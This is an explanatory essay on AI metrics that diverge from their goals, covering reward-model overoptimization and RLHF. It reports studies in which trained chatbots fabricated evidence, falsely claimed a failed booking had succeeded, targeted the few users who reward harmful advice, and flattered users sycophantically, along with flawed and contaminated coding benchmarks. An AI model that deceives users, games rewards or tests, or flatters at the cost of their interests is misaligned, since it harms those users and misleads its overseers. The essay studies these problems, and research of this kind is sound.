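In the studies of real organizations, Greve's radio stations and Vaughan's engineers made decisions with serious consequences, but many things changed at once, and the researchers could not randomly assign them to success or failure. A more direct test would give experienced directors the same business decision, tell some that the metric had risen and others that it had fallen, and count how many in each group asked for an independent measure of the intended goal.

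## Training experiments in which an AI's proxy score and true score diverge

AI researchers can plan an independent measure of their goal before training starts and compare it with the proxy score at every stage. Such comparisons were seldom possible at Wells Fargo or Facebook, and company directors who want an independent measure usually have to ask for one after the metric has risen.

### Training against a reward model

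A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to continue text and imitate example answers. Developers often improve it by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). First, people see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means 95%. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This last step can repeat thousands of times without anyone reading an answer.

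A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes *n* answers to each question, and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

Both methods change the chatbot's answers, and researchers measure the change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if nothing has changed. The divergence here is from the starting model, and the answers may have become better or worse. Suppose the chatbot's answers are half short and half long before training, and 90% long afterward. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. For best-of-*n* sampling, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

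Developers usually try to limit this distance. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the average reward score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. This penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kinds of answers the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

### A large model in place of people

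Tracking real human preferences throughout training would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers kept 10% of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

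They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. The stage after the peak is called *overoptimization*.

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas describe the gold score:

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling
- *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

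In the first formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gains. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1, and the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of *d*.

| Distance *d* | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | -2.4 |

The gold score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5. By *d* = 10 the gain is gone, although the proxy score is twice what it was at the peak. Nothing in the proxy column marks the peak. If β were 0.05, the gold score would keep rising until *d* = 10, and the proxy column could look the same. A developer who has only the proxy scores therefore can't tell whether to stop at 5 or at 10.

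These values make the arithmetic easy but are unrealistic for best-of-*n* sampling, which would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, where *d* is about 3.2. They chose the first formula after looking only at results for up to 1,000 answers, so its good fit at 60,000 was a successful prediction.

The second formula falls more slowly after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.4 when *d* is about 2.7 and returns to zero when *d* is about 7.4. The formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the several alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fit worse.

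Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which a relationship breaks down outside ordinary conditions. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons the proxy was trained on, the proxy will keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. The researchers had seen optimized chatbots write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

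### What moves the peak

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices only slightly better than chance.

When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, so the larger chatbot did not overoptimize sooner. It gained less from training because it was better to begin with. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

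The KL penalty raised the chatbot's proxy score at a given distance from the original model but did not improve its gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning moves the chatbot much further than best-of-*n* sampling does for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

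Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Gao and colleagues used the second formula to calculate the effect of dividing the distance into equal stages and training a new proxy at each. In the example with β = 0.5, going straight to *d* = 4 gives a gold score of 1.2, while four stages of length 1 give 4.0. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

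Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in other settings. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues reported it for methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Others have reduced the fall by combining several reward models.

### How much optimization the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. The limit from their model grows with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

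The logarithm comes from a limit on what training can learn from comparisons. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* different answers, and in the model a choice among uncompared answers is a random guess, so training can do no better than find the best of the compared answers. But the best of a large random group is only a little better than the best of a small one. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

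To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They had 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions, and they recorded the highest average gold score they could reach by using each proxy to choose among the answers.

For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a formula in which gains grow with the square root of *M* and 57% for one in which they grow in proportion to *M*. But plain log *M*, without the square root, explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell the two apart. The square root of log *M* fit the larger proxies better than plain log *M* when the labels were free of error. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, plain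 log *M* fit the smallest proxy slightly better. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Under their rule that *K* should grow about as fast as log *M*, ten times as many comparisons justify having best-of-*n* sampling choose among roughly ten times as many answers.

The fits support this rule only indirectly, because they concern how high the gold score can get, not where the developer should stop. The formula also doesn't predict how far the score falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues only chose among answers that an existing chatbot had written, or gave the better-scoring ones more weight. They leave training the chatbot itself, and tests with human preferences, to later work.

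### The gold model's own mistakes

In both experiments the "true" score comes from another model. If the gold model and the proxy both score a confident tone highly, a chatbot that learns to sound confident will raise both scores, and this will count as an improvement even if it serves people no better. Gao and colleagues consider this gap between the gold model's labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They also suspect that their reward models, which all used the same architecture, tend to make similar mistakes.

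Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and their proxies from different model families, which makes shared mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. With real people as judges, the true score might peak earlier than it did in either experiment.

The chatbots were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. Gao and colleagues expect that more capable systems may one day do so, and warn that their curves might then no longer hold.

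### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers instead of a gold model. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues trained small models (about 7 billion parameters), then paid people to judge whether the models' output was correct. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

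For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried a reward model built for that task and a general one trained on preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
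|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, they wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the judges' tests. The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't simply trying less hard.

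These results seemed to show that people could be fooled by the same flaws that the training had exploited. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they describe as major bugs in the code. They argue that these made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

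The critique concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models more than how people judged them. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so approval and correctness can diverge in this way. But the study is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF causes this divergence. In the LessWrong version, the critics add that they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

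The programming task also resembles a newer method, in which developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. Wang and colleagues argue that the problem remains. A check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid proof, and a model may learn to produce either.

### Training on users' approval

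Companies can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings, which cost them nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.

In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure. After training, it claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting where users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, the chatbot learned to give it. Ratings went up in both settings. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and Williams and colleagues used a separate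 language model to detect most of it.

Their most worrying result came from the therapy setting when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while giving the others appropriate advice. If 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement, giving everyone good advice earns 980 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 20. Treating the two groups differently earns all 1,000, which raises the approval rate from 98% to 100%. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

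Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no better at finding the problem. In the 2% case, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. The tests were independent of the users' ratings, but they didn't include the users the chatbot had learned to exploit.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

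Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided in advance that some would reward harmful advice, so their experiment shows that a model can learn to identify such users if they exist, not how common they are. They admit that one of their settings was unrealistic. They also cited Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but critics have since made that evidence much weaker. One of those critics is Micah Carroll, who helped lead the work on user feedback. OpenAI's overly flattering 2025 ChatGPT update is a real case for comparison, but it was not a controlled experiment.

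### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to beat a competitor. They showed 20 simulated people two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, asked which they preferred, and trained the model on the winners. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful and used another language model to check the messages for false or harmful content.

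The table shows the results of the second method for two models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7%, 7.2% |
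| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8%, 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model won more often and misled people more often, but the paper's abstract makes the trade-off look larger than it was. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing it rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen under the simpler method, where Qwen's vote share rose by 2.4 points.

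The small rise in misleading sales pitches can't explain most of Llama's success at selling. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that an honest one would have lost, these pitches would account for only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The rest presumably came from more persuasive wording, or from exaggeration too mild for the checking model to flag. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitch to the original in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

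Llama's social media posts are the exception, since they became both more popular and more accurate. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, and training brought their rates closer together. Perhaps the simulated audience favoured a style of post that tends to contain a moderate number of errors, so training made Qwen less accurate and Llama more accurate, but two models are too few to tell.

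## Records of AI in use, from chatbot approval to coding output

A company with an AI product in daily use has records of what users clicked or what employees produced, but no gold score. A metric taken from these records can mislead the company in two ways. A metric *outruns* its aim when both improve but the metric improves much more, as when a team writes three times as much code and releases a third more software. The team is still better off than before, though by less than the increase in code suggests. A metric *conceals a loss* when it improves while the aim gets worse, so the team would have done better to change nothing.

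### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful".

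OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made a model more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself. One added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

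A modest shift in the weights given to training signals can make training favour flattery, although nobody has decided that it should. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total and clicks the rest, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

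Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's general behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each new model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh good metrics against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the metrics. By Sunday 27 April it saw that this was a mistake, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

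The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that the one that did best in the A/B test was known internally as HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praise users.

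The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a fairly specific objection.

HH's metrics hid a loss, at least by OpenAI's own standard, because the company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. HH would have succeeded if the only aim had been to please people in the A/B test. The complaints after the launch came from the most vocal users and don't show that most people disliked the new version. Perhaps people enjoy flattery in a single conversation but find it embarrassing once they compare screenshots and see that the chatbot flatters everyone.

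The rollback didn't remove the problem either, because it restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. HH had presumably been tested against GG, in which case the A/B test compared two sycophantic chatbots.

### Return visits as a measure of success

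OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) told users that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether they had done what they came for. It said that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked. But the company also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

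Return visits are a better measure than time spent, since a slow, rambling chatbot can keep people busy without helping them. But HH had done well on daily returns only four months earlier, and a count of return visits doesn't show why people came back. They may return because yesterday's answer solved a problem, because it didn't, or because only the chatbot praises their ideas.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, because lonely people may chat more. Either way, a company would have been wrong to count their visits as proof of satisfaction.

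Some harm was too rare to show up in averages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was online for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, a less flattering model. It later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 70 people in an A/B test with 100,000 participants. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, not signs of distress.

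Outside psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to improving ChatGPT, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted, he wanted to make more use of signals from users, including one-click feedback, because using them had raised daily users so much. He thought the company had dealt with the worst effects.

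The same article attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on millions of daily comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. According to the excerpts ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily in this way did little better, though no worse, on internal tests of science or reasoning.

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users, around 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose it every day. Some protested that its successor lacked its warmth, partly because of added safeguards meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Their attachment was real, but it doesn't show whether the relationship was good for them.

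### How people rate flattering answers

The GPT-4o episode had no control group, but psychologists and computer scientists have tested the effect of sycophancy directly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Eleven leading AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

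They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other half used a non-sycophantic one. The table compares the two groups. Its figure for quality comes from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

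| Participants' rating | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| How far they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | 10% lower |

They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that went by quality ratings and return visits would therefore have picked the version that left people less willing to make peace. Making the tone warmer or more neutral did not significantly change how people judged the conflict, and neither did telling them that the advice came from a human. The preprint suggests that the effect arose partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

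Whether this is a loss depends partly on who was right. In the two experiments with invented scenarios, the Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live chats, no outsider judged the conflict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Every participant talked to one of the two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers also asked only about intentions and didn't check whether anyone apologized. The experiments are good evidence that approval can rise while judgement suffers, but how large the harm is outside the laboratory is unknown.

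In the laboratory, chatbots trained on simulated users' approval learned to exploit the few users who rewarded harmful advice. Records of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for chats that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. Chats with moderate or severe potential to do so received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than chats in general. Most people probably never click either thumb, so these ratings may not represent everyone, but they are the ratings a company would train on.

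### A company that doubled its pull requests

Metrics are easier to compare with outcomes in programming, because software records most steps of the work. A programmer who finishes a change submits a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews it, and then somebody merges it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

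The number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A study by He and colleagues compared how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Its main estimate is that AI raised output by about 50%. Two other methods gave smaller effects, one of them not statistically significant, so it is more certain that AI raised output than by how much.

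A public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues looked for signs of this, but found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Output rose when each developer started using AI and barely changed when the company announced the target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. These findings are good evidence against deliberate gaming, but they don't show that the extra code was valuable, since AI may use more lines to do the same job. Bug fixes also grew faster than other kinds of work, and nobody could tell whether they repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

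The largest change was in code review, which the target didn't measure.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company as a whole had handled before, it now handled 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so the reviewers had fallen behind the growing volume rather than become lazy.

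The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. A collapse in quality should have made reverts more common, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and people were now reading a smaller share of the code. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and losing that might take years to matter. The pull request count did not show that the company had changed how it checked its work, though no one has shown that the change was for the worse.

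Other evidence on quality is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI, a vendor that monitors 22,000 developers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. Total incidents would rise even faster if the number of pull requests also grew. These figures would show a hidden loss if AI caused the increase, but they come from a vendor and lack the comparisons that He and colleagues made. Both findings could be true, because reverts miss most bugs and companies differ.

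Thin review also occurs outside companies with targets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents for popular public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Maintainers may have read some of these without commenting.

### More code, slightly more software

He and colleagues followed code only until shortly after the company merged it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed it through to released software and its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

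| What they counted | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to something a customer could use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally at some stage and human effort stays at 1, multiplying the AI's contribution by *u* gives an output of (0.5*u*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3). Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add.

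A manager who counted commits would have reported a gain of 180% when releases, which are closer to the goal, had risen by 30%. The extra releases are still an improvement if they are any good, but the evidence for that is weaker. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps has generally grown since mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience.

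Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. They measure use by downloads or the number of ratings, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves, which might account for much of the benefit. If the aim is software that more people use, the metric has diverged from the goal, because code output has risen sharply while use has so far stagnated. But nobody has shown that users are worse off.

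### Felt and measured speed

Programmers' own sense of their speed is another common metric. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested it in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them roughly 20% faster.

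This is the clearest case in programming of a good impression hiding a loss, though it involves 16 people and tools that are now well out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

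The main problem with the experiment was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026. But the experiment also shows that a tool's popularity can undermine independent tests of it, because a fair comparison needs people who are willing to work without the tool.

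METR then returned to self-reports with a survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value even when people judge their speed correctly, partly because they use AI for jobs that were previously not worth doing. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but hardly need it.

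The estimates of value may be too high as well. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Targets for using AI

Some companies have tracked how much AI their employees use rather than what they produce, often by counting *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and in 2026 it began ranking employees' token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder. In May, the Financial Times reported that some employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings (Fortune, 2026). Amazon says the numbers don't affect performance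 reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that managers look at them.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely describes the same behaviour at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. At Meta, an engineer created the leaderboard. The reports rely largely on unnamed employees and don't show how common the practice is, so a company can't use them to estimate how much of its recorded AI use is real.

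Token-use targets are presumably meant to get employees to learn to use AI productively. Pointless tasks raise token use without helping them learn this, and the company still pays for the tokens. Token counts are easier to inflate than pull request counts, because an employee can use up tokens by leaving an agent running over lunch, while a pull request has to contain a change that somebody is willing to merge.

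## Audits of AI test scores

AI developers compare their models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A benchmark score is meant to measure an ability, such as repairing software, but it can rise without that ability for several reasons. The model's training data may have included the tasks and their solutions, which researchers call *contamination*. This has the same effect as teaching Koretz's applicants the 40 words on the vocabulary test. The model may also get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the file that contains the answers. Or the scoring may be faulty and accept incomplete answers. Faulty scoring can also make a model look worse than it is, by rejecting correct answers.

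### Tests that rejected correct repairs

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model gets a description of a fault and the code from before a person fixed it. The model writes a repair, and automatic tests that it can't see check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had removed the bad problems they found in an older version. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether flaws in the problems were the cause.

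OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description doesn't mention. For example, one test looks for a function with a particular name, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests check for three.

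These faults lower scores. The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, and a model that scored above it would probably have had some other help.

OpenAI found signs of such help. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added this setting. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other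 developers to do the same.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI chose to examine problems that models often failed, so its 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if every problem outside the audit were sound, 16% of the set would be flawed, well above Epoch's estimate.

### The replacement benchmark

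OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the total). Software engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

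Some tests were again too strict, but others checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only sound tasks could score at most 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Tests that check too little may explain many of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorized answers may explain others.

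The broken tasks account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, even if models went from passing none of them to passing all of them. At least 27 points must have come from tasks that OpenAI did not judge broken. Models could also have memorized some of those, but in February OpenAI had found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-bench Pro than in the older benchmark. The models' ability grew, though probably by less than the score did.

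New questions are a more direct check on contamination. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also used two flaws that nobody had yet reported, so it can't have memorized published attacks on them. Contamination may have helped Astra reach 100% on ExploitBench, but it doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol.

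### Whether people would accept the code

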